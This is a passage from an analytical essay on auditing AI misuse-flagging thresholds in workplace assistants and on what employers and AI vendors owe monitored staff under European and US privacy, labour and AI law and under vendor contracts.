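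The audit also needs scores for prompts that nobody flagged. Foundry can supply rough scores, since a prompt graded low falls just below a medium threshold. With inference hooks, the customer's own server could store the scores. Communication Compliance reports only matches, so the auditor would have to sort the other prompts herself, perhaps with a second classifier or a list of keywords. The sampling weights stay correct even if the sorting is crude, because they depend only on how many prompts she drew at random from each band.

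An auditor can also plant known misuse. If she sends 200 realistic prompts from test accounts and the system flags 150, its recall on those prompts is 75%, give or take about six percentage points. She can then check whether anyone opened the flags, how long it took and whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion.

Planted prompts test only the kinds of misuse the auditor thought of, and a badly planned test can mislead her. In Insider Risk Management, the absence of an alert may mean only that the test account has had no triggering event. The vendor's abuse monitoring may also detect the planted prompts. Since the vendor would hold the company responsible, someone should probably warn the vendor before the test.

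### Testing for selective thresholds

An auditor who suspects that a company treats some groups differently can start with counts. These figures are invented:

| Group | Prompts | Flags | Confirmed | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims office facing closure | 5,000 | 250 | 10 | 5% | 4% |
| Sales | 5,000 | 5 | 4 | 0.1% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 1% | 20% |

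The precision of the flags suggests that the claims office's high flag rate and the sales team's low one may reflect how the company set up flagging more than how staff behaved. Only one in 25 of the claims office's flags is correct, as you would expect if the company had lowered the threshold there or added keywords about redundancy. The sales team has few flags and nearly all are correct, as you would expect if the threshold were so high that only the most blatant misuse was flagged.

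But neither pattern proves anything. The trainer's department would look much like the claims office under the same settings, because so much of its harmless work resembles misuse. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) showed the same problem in police searches. The share of searches that find something can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to both, because that share is an average over strong and weak cases, while the standard is visible only in the weakest cases that officers still search.

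A more direct test is to send identical prompts from test accounts in each group. If "What would I be owed if the office closed?" is flagged only when sent from the claims office's account, the settings differ. The auditor could also sample prompts from every group and score them all at one setting.

She should also check what the counts measure. With inference hooks, each request includes the whole conversation, so one denied message can lead to another denial every time the employee types something new. Ten denials might come from one prompt. According to Qiyang, Foundry's report on potentially abusive users can use a score threshold or simply take the top N users. The top-N method lists users even in a month when nobody did anything wrong.

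People not covered by a policy produce no flags for the auditor to compare. However, Microsoft's *RM168843* describes an aggregate count of their matches, which the auditor can use instead. If that count rose after the sales team was no longer covered by the policy, the auditor would have reason to look further without having read anyone's messages.

The dates of changes can be as informative as the counts. Suppose an administrator changed thresholds in 24 separate sessions over a year, during which the company had three disputes with staff. Two-week windows around the disputes would cover 42 of 365 days. If the timing of the sessions were unrelated to the disputes, about three sessions should fall inside the windows, and the chance of nine or more doing so would be about 1 in 1,000. The auditor should choose the windows before she looks at the log, because in almost any log she could find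 some event close to some change.

Even nine wouldn't prove bad faith, since a bitter dispute can produce real threats. It matters which way the threshold moved and for whom. A company that lowers the threshold for threats across all its offices has a plausible reason. Raising the sales team's threshold the week before an inspection and lowering it again the week after would be harder to explain. An auditor who checked only the current settings would miss both changes.

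### Auditing without reading everyone's prompts

Sampling unflagged prompts exposes the private text of people whom the system had not flagged. At the higher threshold, reviewers in the invented organisation read about 50 harmless prompts a day, so one random sample of 3,000 exposes about as much private text as 60 days of wrong flags. The sample of 75,000 would expose about as much as six working years of wrong flags. An organisation that raised its threshold partly to protect privacy could lose that benefit through a single audit.

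Pseudonyms help a little, because an auditor comparing groups needs to know an employee's department but not her name. In a department of three, though, the department alone may identify her. Two-person access is stronger. One person reads the text, another holds the names, and both must agree before the two are connected. This makes casual snooping harder, but it doesn't help much if both people report to the manager who wants to know who complained.

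Short retention protects everyone's privacy and makes audits harder. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic's feed has left out the names of files and documents, even in entries from before that date. This protects an employee who uploaded a file called "Grievance against my manager", but once she deletes the file, an auditor can't find out what it was. Deletion can also hurt the employee. If a monitoring tool permanently deletes a chat through the Compliance API, she has no record to show that her prompt was harmless unless the company saved a copy.

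A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping records of settings longer than it keeps prompts. A record that somebody raised a threshold from 10 to 40 exposes very little about the staff, so the company could keep it for years, and some laws set a minimum retention period for logs. It could delete the sampled prompts within weeks, once a second reader has checked the verdicts, and keep only the totals. It could also start with the change log and planted prompts, which expose nobody, then read the prompts just below the threshold, and take a large random sample only if the earlier results look bad.

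### Who should do the audit

Internal auditors have the easiest access, since they can ask for the settings, the prompts and the staff directory, and talk to the administrator. But they work for the company, which can stop a test when the results are unwelcome, as U.S. Bancorp did. An internal audit team that reports to the board rather than the head of compliance would be harder to silence.

Worker representatives are much more independent of management but usually have much less access. They have strong reasons to look for wrong flags and for thresholds aimed at one office, and weaker reasons to look for misuse that the system missed. Flag rates by department, the dates of threshold changes and the results of planted prompts would let them check a good deal without reading colleagues' messages. They also know things an auditor might not, such as when rumours of the closure began.

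The vendor knows which classifier version ran on which day and could rerun an old version if it kept a copy. But it can't tell why an administrator changed a setting, and it has an interest in finding that its product works. An outside auditor doesn't have that interest but depends on the customer for access and usually for her fee. She could partly offset this dependence if the contract let her choose which dates and departments to audit and get version records directly from the vendor.

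### What certificates cover

Customers often ask vendors for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, but neither normally shows whether a misuse-flagging threshold is adequate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI. A certification body checks that an organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and effects on people, monitored its systems and corrected problems, within a scope the organisation defines. The standard includes controls on event logs but sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum recall, so a company could be certified with a threshold that misses most misuse, as long as it managed the risk as the standard requires.

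A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. It always covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The accountant might check that the provider's staff approved each change to a classifier before releasing it, but wouldn't normally check whether the new version flags more harmless prompts.

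SOC 2 reports also typically list controls that the provider expects its customers to operate. A threshold that the customer chooses would naturally belong on that list, so the accountant would not have tested it. The insurance company could therefore have a clean report on its vendor while its own sales team remained exempt.

### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and an auditor could compare flag rates in a similar way.

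For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that unclear definitions and trouble getting data had also hampered the auditors.

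Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Relying on complaints would probably work even less well for a law on flagging thresholds, because an employee may never learn that she was flagged, whereas a job candidate at least knows she was rejected.

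## What the deploying organisation owes the people it monitors

Employers in Europe and the United States may generally monitor how staff use an AI assistant. The main laws on workplace monitoring regulate why an employer monitors, what it tells staff and how it acts on the results. None of them specifies how sensitive a misuse threshold may be, but changing the threshold can affect any of these three things.

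Suppose the insurance company lowers its alert threshold from ten risky prompts a day to four, but only in the claims office it plans to close. It explains that customer data may have leaked from that office. Some duties apply as soon as the company makes this change, while others apply only once it acts on an alert.

| Duty | Applies to the lower threshold | Applies to a decision after an alert |
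|---|---|---|
| Purpose and proportion, under European privacy law | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes, if the change raises the risk to staff | Yes, as part of the same assessment |
| Works council's agreement, in Germany | Probably | The employer must hear the council before any dismissal |
| US ban on spying on workers' organising | Yes, if organising is the target | Yes, if the company punishes organising |
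| Whistleblower protection | Rarely | Yes |
| Limits on automated decisions | Usually not | Yes, if no human really decides |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Partly | Yes |

### A purpose the company can prove

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a specific purpose and a legal ground for monitoring. Consent is rarely a valid ground, because few employees can freely refuse their employer. Most employers rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, which they must weigh against their employees' interests. The UK kept broadly the same rules after leaving the EU.

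The GDPR also limits how the company can reuse prompts. If it collected them to stop leaks of customer data, it generally can't use them for a purpose incompatible with that one. Lowering the threshold from ten prompts to four doesn't by itself change the purpose. The lower threshold still serves the purpose the company announced if the software counts only prompts that contain customers' details, but if it also counts prompts about redundancy or the union, the company is monitoring for another purpose as well.

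The company must be able to show that it complies. Since Microsoft's audit log doesn't record reasons, the company would need its own note from the day of the change, naming the suspected leak and the person who approved the lower threshold. That note would be much more convincing than an explanation written after a complaint.

US federal law has no general rule like this for private employers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, with exceptions for consent and for some monitoring in the ordinary course of business. Consent can be limited, as it was in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), decided under an earlier version of the law. A supervisor had listened to a saleswoman's call with a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that she had agreed only to the monitoring of sales calls, and that the business exception covered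 a personal call only until the listener could tell it was personal.

Employers now usually ask staff to accept monitoring of everything on company systems, which leaves little room for that argument. The law is also more lenient about stored messages. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), another appeals court let an insurer search an agent's email on the insurer's servers because it provided the email service. Courts might treat prompts stored by an outside vendor differently. Neither exception depends on whether the threshold is four or ten.

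### Activity the company may not target

The US National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on that activity or give the impression of doing so. If the company lowered the threshold a week after claims staff began discussing a union, the timing would be evidence against it even if there had also been a leak.

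Single prompts are harder to classify. A claims handler who asks the assistant what she would be owed if the office closed is acting alone, so the Act may not protect her. If she asks the assistant to draft a petition for her colleagues to sign, the Act probably does protect her.

In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed a stricter test. The Board would have presumed that an employer broke the law if its surveillance as a whole would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. The Board never adopted the proposal, and an acting general counsel withdrew it in February 2025. Employees therefore have to rely on older case law, which developed mostly around employers watching particular organisers and is poorly suited to software that scores everyone.

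Whistleblower laws usually take effect later, when an employer retaliates. Under a 2019 EU directive, if a whistleblower shows that she reported wrongdoing and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its action. In the United States, employees of listed companies have similar protection if they report certain kinds of fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that such an employee needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to its decision to act against her.

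Suppose a claims handler reports the misleading letters from sales, and the company dismisses her a month later over her alerts. If she shows that the report played a part, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Proving this would be difficult if her prompts raised alerts only because her office had a lower threshold. But if the company acts against her when she has only asked the assistant how to report the letters, she may have no protection, because a question to an assistant isn't necessarily a report.

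### Whether the lower threshold is proportionate

The leading European case concerns a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, who used a work Yahoo Messenger account to write to his brother and fiancée. His employer recorded the messages and dismissed him. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life.

The Court's list of points for national courts to check includes whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand, how much it read, how many people saw what it read, and whether it had good reasons. Courts should also check whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the employer did with the results, and what safeguards the employee had. An employer needs a stronger reason to read messages than to record that somebody sent them.

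Singling out one office isn't necessarily disproportionate. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras aimed at supermarket tills, because the manager had found large stock losses and the filming lasted only ten days. It warned that a slight suspicion of theft wouldn't justify covert filming. An insurance company with evidence of a leak from the claims office could argue that lowering the threshold there for two weeks intrudes on fewer people than lowering it everywhere. The argument fails if the evidence is a rumour or the lower threshold has no end date.

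The company should also look at what reviewers find in the extra flags. In the earlier audit example, the claims office produced 250 flags, of which reviewers confirmed ten. Suppose the old threshold would have produced 60 flags and nine confirmed cases. The new threshold then adds 190 flags, and reviewers read harmless text in 189 of them to find one more case. If that case is the sale of customers' medical records, the company might still justify the change. If it is a passport number that an employee pasted by mistake, a warning on her own screen would probably work as well, without anybody reading her prompts.

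### The impact assessment

Under the GDPR, an employer must assess the impact of monitoring in advance if it is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as systematic monitoring of staff usually is. The employer must explain in the assessment why the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and review the assessment when the risk changes. This duty comes closest to regulating the threshold itself, since a company that lowered it from ten to four would have to explain in writing why four is necessary when ten was enough before.

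Its weakness is that staff may never see the document. Employers normally send it to the regulator in advance only if they can't reduce a high risk.

In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to choose the least intrusive method and to ask workers or their representatives for their views during the assessment, unless there is a good reason not to. The regulator marked the guidance as under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025. The advice on keeping monitoring proportionate is still useful, but employers shouldn't rely on the advice about automated decisions.

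California's privacy regulations have imposed a similar requirement since January 2026. Larger businesses must do a risk assessment if they use automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. The deadline is the end of 2027 for monitoring that began before 2026 and continues. Businesses must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, including one that makes harm to people more likely. Lowering the threshold for one office could well be such a change if it sends many more harmless prompts to reviewers.

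### What staff need to know

The GDPR requires the company to tell staff what data it collects, why, on what legal ground, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. The company must also tell them before using the data for a new purpose. A claims handler told only that the company "may monitor use of IT systems" would hardly expect a reviewer to read her prompts.

The company probably doesn't have to publish the alert threshold, and it would have a decent reason to keep it private, because someone who knew that alerts began at four could stop at three. But it could tell the claims office that closer monitoring applies there, which kinds of prompt count, who reads them and when the arrangement ends, without helping a thief much.

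Announcing the change might still warn the person the company suspects. European law allows covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, and the company would need to show that giving notice would defeat an investigation into serious wrongdoing, not just that it wanted to keep the closure quiet.

Some US states also require notice. Since May 2022 New York employers that monitor electronic communications have had to give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have comparable laws. A general notice given on an employee's first day can satisfy these laws, and the employer wouldn't normally need to give a new one to lower a flagging threshold years later.

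### Who the company must consult

Germany gives employees much more influence over the setting. An elected works council must agree before an employer introduces or uses technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

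In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT. Staff used it in a browser with private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. An enterprise assistant that keeps prompts for reviewers does let the employer see them. Because German law covers the use of the technology as well as its introduction, a council could argue that lowering a flagging threshold from ten to four in one office needs its agreement. Writing the thresholds, and who may change them, into the original agreement could avoid the dispute.

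The council's agreement doesn't make excessive monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about staff data that a German company had moved to cloud software. It held that workplace agreements must comply with the GDPR's main principles and that courts can fully review whether they do. An employee could therefore challenge the threshold of four even if her representatives had accepted it.

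Elsewhere, consultation usually lets staff comment on a decision but not block it. In the United States, the labour board held in 1997 that an employer with a unionised workforce had to bargain before installing hidden cameras. A union could argue that prompt monitoring is similar, but employees without a union would have nobody to make that argument for them.

### Whether a misuse classifier is "high-risk"

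The EU's AI Act adds duties for employers that use "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Recital 57, part of the Act's explanatory text, warns that such systems may undermine workers' rights to data protection and privacy.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category broadly. A system can qualify by monitoring people without evaluating them, even if the monitoring doesn't affect pay or any other formal term of employment. "Behaviour" includes whether someone follows workplace rules or might break them, with "employee risk profiling" as an example. Microsoft's template for risky AI usage, which feeds an individual risk score, fits that description closely.

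But the same draft excludes systems that employers use purely to protect property and company assets, or exclusively to meet outside legal obligations. The insurance company could reply that it profiles employees to protect customer data. The draft doesn't explain how employee risk profiling can be an example of the category when so much of such profiling is meant to protect assets. The words "purely" and "exclusively" suggest that the exclusion would end once HR used the scores to discipline people for breaking other rules, though a court might disagree.

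A general content filter, such as a guardrail in Microsoft Foundry, is probably outside the category. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and Microsoft supplies the filter to block harmful content for any user. If the insurance company sent the filter's results to a disciplinary queue, it might take on a provider's legal duties.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take the company's system out of the high-risk category because, according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's analysis, reaches the same conclusion about profiling. A classifier that labels one prompt may not profile anybody, but a daily count under an employee's name probably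 does. The Commission's draft guidelines also treat connected components as one system if their joint output influences a decision about a person.

The draft wouldn't classify a tool as high-risk if it supports workers in their tasks, doesn't push them to produce more and flags possible mistakes only to them. A pop-up that warned only the claims handler about a passport number would therefore be less intrusive and easier to run.

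The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview dates this ban to February 2025. The ban probably does not cover analysing the text of a prompt for the "emotional outbursts" that Microsoft's stress indicators look for, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules for workplace systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared in final form, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

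The guidelines are also still a draft. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Many current products may remain exempt even after the Act's high-risk rules take effect. Systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 will be covered only if their design changes significantly on or after that date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Moving a threshold from ten to four is probably not a design change, since the vendor built the setting for customers to adjust. Replacing the classifier might be one, so a vendor's update could create duties for a private employer that didn't request it.

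Where the rules do apply, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and must follow the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a vendor's instructions allowed only thresholds between eight and 20, for example, an employer that set a threshold of four would breach the duty to follow instructions. The article does not require the employer to meet a particular false positive rate.

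Employers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Six months is at least 181 days, so if Microsoft's insider-risk audit log and untriaged alerts count as such logs, their retention periods of 180 and 120 days would be too short. An employer could export both to keep them longer.

The Act doesn't replace older duties to inform and consult workers (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*). A German works council therefore doesn't have to wait until December 2027 to be informed and consulted.

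### Human judgement before consequences

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An alert that only puts a prompt in a reviewer's queue usually isn't such a decision, so the article rarely applies to the threshold. Automatically suspending the claims handler's account might be such a decision, especially if she couldn't work without it.

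A decision can still count as automated when a person has the final say. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an insider-risk score could count as an automated decision if managers nearly always acted on it.

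The UK loosened its version of the rule in February 2026. Employers may now make more decisions by software alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. They must still tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

California's rules on automated decisions cover dismissal, suspension, promotion and pay, and businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An insurance company whose reviewer meets these conditions could therefore avoid the rules.

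The reviewer's workload is therefore legally relevant. The European Commission lists competence, training, authority and support among the things that human overseers of high-risk systems need. If a threshold of four prompts a day produces so many alerts that one reviewer has only a few seconds for each, the company will struggle to show that she exercised any judgement, or to justify the threshold by pointing to her review.

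Several US states have approached the problem through discrimination law or employment bills, with mixed results:

- In October 2025 California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have required notice of automated systems and a human reviewer before an employer relied mainly on one to discipline or dismiss somebody. He considered it too broad.
- California's civil rights rules, in force since the same month, apply discrimination law to automated systems that help make employment decisions, and require employers to keep the related records for four years.
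- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal. It also bans uses that have a discriminatory effect.
- A Texas law that took effect on the same day bans AI systems that someone deploys with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove that intent.

If most people in the claims office were women over 50, and the lower threshold led the company to discipline more of them than of their colleagues elsewhere for the same conduct, the company would face more legal risk under the Illinois law than under the Texas one.

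### Contesting an alert

Under the GDPR, the claims handler can ask for a copy of the data about her, have inaccurate data corrected and object to monitoring based on the company's legitimate interests. These rights could cover alerts, reviewers' notes and risk scores, though the company may withhold some material to protect other people or an investigation. Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to give people a way to complain to them about data protection.

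A record that the software raised an alert on 3 March may be accurate even if the alert was wrong. The company should then keep the date, add that the prompt was harmless, and send that correction to everyone who received the original score.

When a decision relies on a high-risk system and seriously affects someone, the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. This right presumably has little use before December 2027 because it depends on the high-risk classification. US employees generally have no federal right to see or appeal a misuse flag, though those in California can request their personal data under state privacy law. Employers can also dismiss most US employees without having to prove a good reason.

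Even in Europe, the claims handler can't contest an alert she doesn't know about. A company that wanted its appeals to work would tell her about the alert once any investigation allowed it, show her the prompts, the rule they matched and the threshold that applied, and give the appeal to someone who hadn't handled the alert. If she sent five risky prompts that day, they would have raised no alert in any other office, and whoever hears her appeal needs to know that before comparing her record with anyone else's.

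## What the vendor answers for

Suppose the claims handler wins her appeal because all five of her prompts were harmless. The insurance company helped cause the alert by setting the threshold at four, and the classifier helped cause it by grading harmless prompts as risky. If the classifier had passed two of them, her count would have stayed at three, too low to trigger an alert. Neither the company nor Microsoft can therefore blame the other for the whole error.

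### What the customer can't change

A customer can choose only from the threshold settings the vendor offers, and these can differ even within one product. According to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, customers can raise the threshold for harmful content, and setting it to 1 turns detection off. IBM fixes the threshold for personal information at 0.8, so an administrator asked to justify that number could say only that IBM chose it. If the filter wrongly flags too many phone numbers, the customer can decide whether to use it but can't make it less sensitive.

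Many customers probably never change the default, in which case the vendor has in effect chosen the threshold. Microsoft also wrote the labels that reverse "low" and "high", and designed logs that leave out the classifier's version. Microsoft says customers are responsible for defining policies and configuring the system, and that on platforms such as Azure AI it shares responsibility with them for the model's design, tuning and integration. Sharing that responsibility is fair when the customer has adapted the model, but customers can't retrain the built-in violence classifier, so they have no real responsibility for how well it works.

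Vendors also advise customers on what to do about people who are flagged. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* suggests that customers consider blocking anyone whose content the safety systems frequently block or flag, with an appeal "where appropriate". The suggestion is based on how often someone is flagged, not on confirmed misuse. In the example at the start, 83% of flags were wrong, so a company that followed the advice literally might block the trainer before it blocked anyone dangerous.

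Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends action against people who repeatedly violate its policies, which assumes that somebody has confirmed the violations. But Anthropic lists warning, slowing down or suspending these people among its basic safeguards, so a small company that adopted only the basic safeguards could suspend staff without anyone to review the flags.

### Permission to turn detection off

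Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn guardrails partly or fully off, and must apply separately to change abuse monitoring. Both options are open only to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. Microsoft's documentation for its older portal also says that customers cannot currently become managed customers.

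Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, described a startup that handles sensitive material and had set its filters to block only high-risk content. The filter still blocked a prompt in which the team found nothing high-risk, and blocked it again after they removed anything that might be misread. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application for modified guardrails, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason, and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status.

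Readers can't judge whether the filter was wrong, because Bell didn't post the prompt. But the refusal had nothing to do with the prompt or the startup's own safeguards. A large insurer with an account team could have applied to run the same text. The rule may be sensible, since Microsoft knows its managed customers and can question them before it turns anything off, but it excludes small organisations with a good case, such as a charity that helps victims of violence.

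When Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing the customer's prompts for human review, but automated review may continue. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, and that customers should be prepared to respond to notices to avoid losing service. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may slow down or suspend the account, or ask the customer to turn human review back on. A law firm that chose modified monitoring to protect its clients could therefore face more mistaken accusations, and might have to disclose the clients' material to answer them.

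Customers can at least check that the storage is off. An approved Azure resource shows "ContentLogging" as false in its settings, and other resources don't show it at all. Microsoft could presumably display the running classifier's version in the same place.

### What the contracts pass on

OpenAI also requires approval for zero data retention and for its own version of modified abuse monitoring. Customers who use either become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. This is reasonable because OpenAI can't supervise prompts it doesn't keep, but it leaves open who is responsible when OpenAI's classifier misleads a customer that does supervise its staff.

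The general contracts don't settle this in the employee's favour either. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made customers responsible for everything that happened under their accounts. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government bodies that buy through a reseller contains a similar clause and requires customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the service. Anthropic's standard terms are dated 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas found that version still in place on 21 October 2026.

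Suppose the insurance company dismisses the trainer over a wrong flag and a tribunal awards her £30,000. The insurer might try to recover the money from the vendor. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic terms described here, the vendor's indemnity (its promise to cover claims by outsiders) applies to intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model copied a novel, but not to an employee's claim for unfair dismissal. Both vendors also exclude most indirect losses and generally limit their liability to the fees for the previous 12 months.

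If the classifier misses a real threat, the contract may require the customer to pay the vendor. Under the standard Anthropic clause that ConductAtlas quotes, the customer must cover Anthropic's costs from outsiders' claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. So if the victim of a threatening letter sued Anthropic, the insurance company could have to pay. Insurers, banks and governments may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small business usually has to accept the standard ones.

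The warranties offer customers little help. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. Anthropic promises its government customers that it developed its services to work as their model cards describe, and that the services' overall security won't materially decrease. If the documentation doesn't give a false positive rate for a setting, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in ten may still match the documentation. The customer would have a stronger claim if the vendor had published a rate of one in a thousand.

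Vendors also reserve the right to suspend service. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend a user, and could suspend the user itself if the customer was slow to act. It promised reasonable efforts to give notice and, in a security emergency, to keep any suspension narrow. Anthropic's government terms let the company suspend service when it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services. According to ConductAtlas, its standard terms allow suspension on wider grounds, including when a supplier withdraws something Anthropic needs. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses from such a suspension.

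Google Cloud's and Amazon's standard terms both cover some copyright claims over what their AI services generate, but not an employee's claim over being wrongly flagged. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before suspending service, while Amazon can suspend service as soon as it gives notice if it sees a security risk.

### Contract terms that affect the setting

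A customer can lose some of its protection by weakening a filter. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, the copyright indemnity lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. Microsoft also requires customers to keep some filters on to qualify for its copyright cover. Raising a violence threshold probably wouldn't affect a copyright claim, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a customer to leave every filter alone. The vendors offer no matching benefit for reducing wrong flags.

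Some suppliers go further and require monitoring. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, reports that customers who use Black Forest Labs' image models through Microsoft must take "reasonable abuse monitoring measures" covering their users' activity. An employer may therefore monitor its designers' prompts partly because a supplier's contract requires it.

The contracts also contain terms that could protect staff. Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services bans customers from making decisions without appropriate human oversight if those decisions may seriously affect someone's job opportunities. It also bans persistent tracking of individuals through their personal data without valid consent. Since employees in the EU can rarely give valid consent to their employer, the tracking ban, read literally, would stop a European insurer from using these services to build its own system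 to track staff over time. Microsoft probably doesn't read the ban that literally, since it sells insider-risk software that does something very similar.

Microsoft can withdraw access from a customer that breaks the code, at its sole discretion. The claims handler could report her employer to Microsoft, but she isn't a party to the contract and probably couldn't enforce it. OpenAI makes customers responsible for getting any consent they need from staff before administrators read employees' conversations. An employer that failed to get required consent would breach its contract with OpenAI, but the contract doesn't give the employee compensation.

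### Three legal routes to the vendor

The EU court's SCHUFA ruling is the most promising European precedent for making a company answer for a score that somebody else acted on. A lender had refused credit to an applicant whom SCHUFA had scored, and SCHUFA wouldn't explain the calculation in detail because it considered the method a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed and ruled that the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

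The ruling still stands, and the court built on it in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. People affected by such a decision are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data. A company that calls its method a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh its interest in secrecy against the individual's interest in an explanation.

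An employee with a misuse flag has a similar problem, because her employer can't explain Microsoft's classifier. But SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR. Microsoft would normally run compliance software on the employer's instructions, which would make it a "processor". The duties on automated decisions fall on controllers, so under the ruling the insurance company would more likely have to answer for the score, and Microsoft would have to help it respond. A vendor could be a controller if it used flags for its own purposes, as OpenAI does when it slows down one suspect user's answers, but a slower answer would hardly affect the user seriously enough for those duties to apply.

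Article 25 of the EU's AI Act can shift responsibility from the vendor to the customer. If a customer changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the customer becomes its "provider", the party with most of the legal duties. From December 2027, if the insurance company started using Foundry's general content filter to find staff to discipline, the company would probably have to test the filter's accuracy, manage its risks and write its technical documentation.

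The company couldn't do this without information about Microsoft's classifier. The Act generally requires the original provider to cooperate, unless that provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A customer could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's help because of one sentence in the vendor's documentation.

Insider-risk software is different because Microsoft already sells it to assess individual employees. A customer that lowers the threshold from ten to four is still using it for that purpose, so Microsoft would remain the provider if the product counts as high-risk. Microsoft would then have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, though the exemption for systems already in use could postpone that requirement for years.

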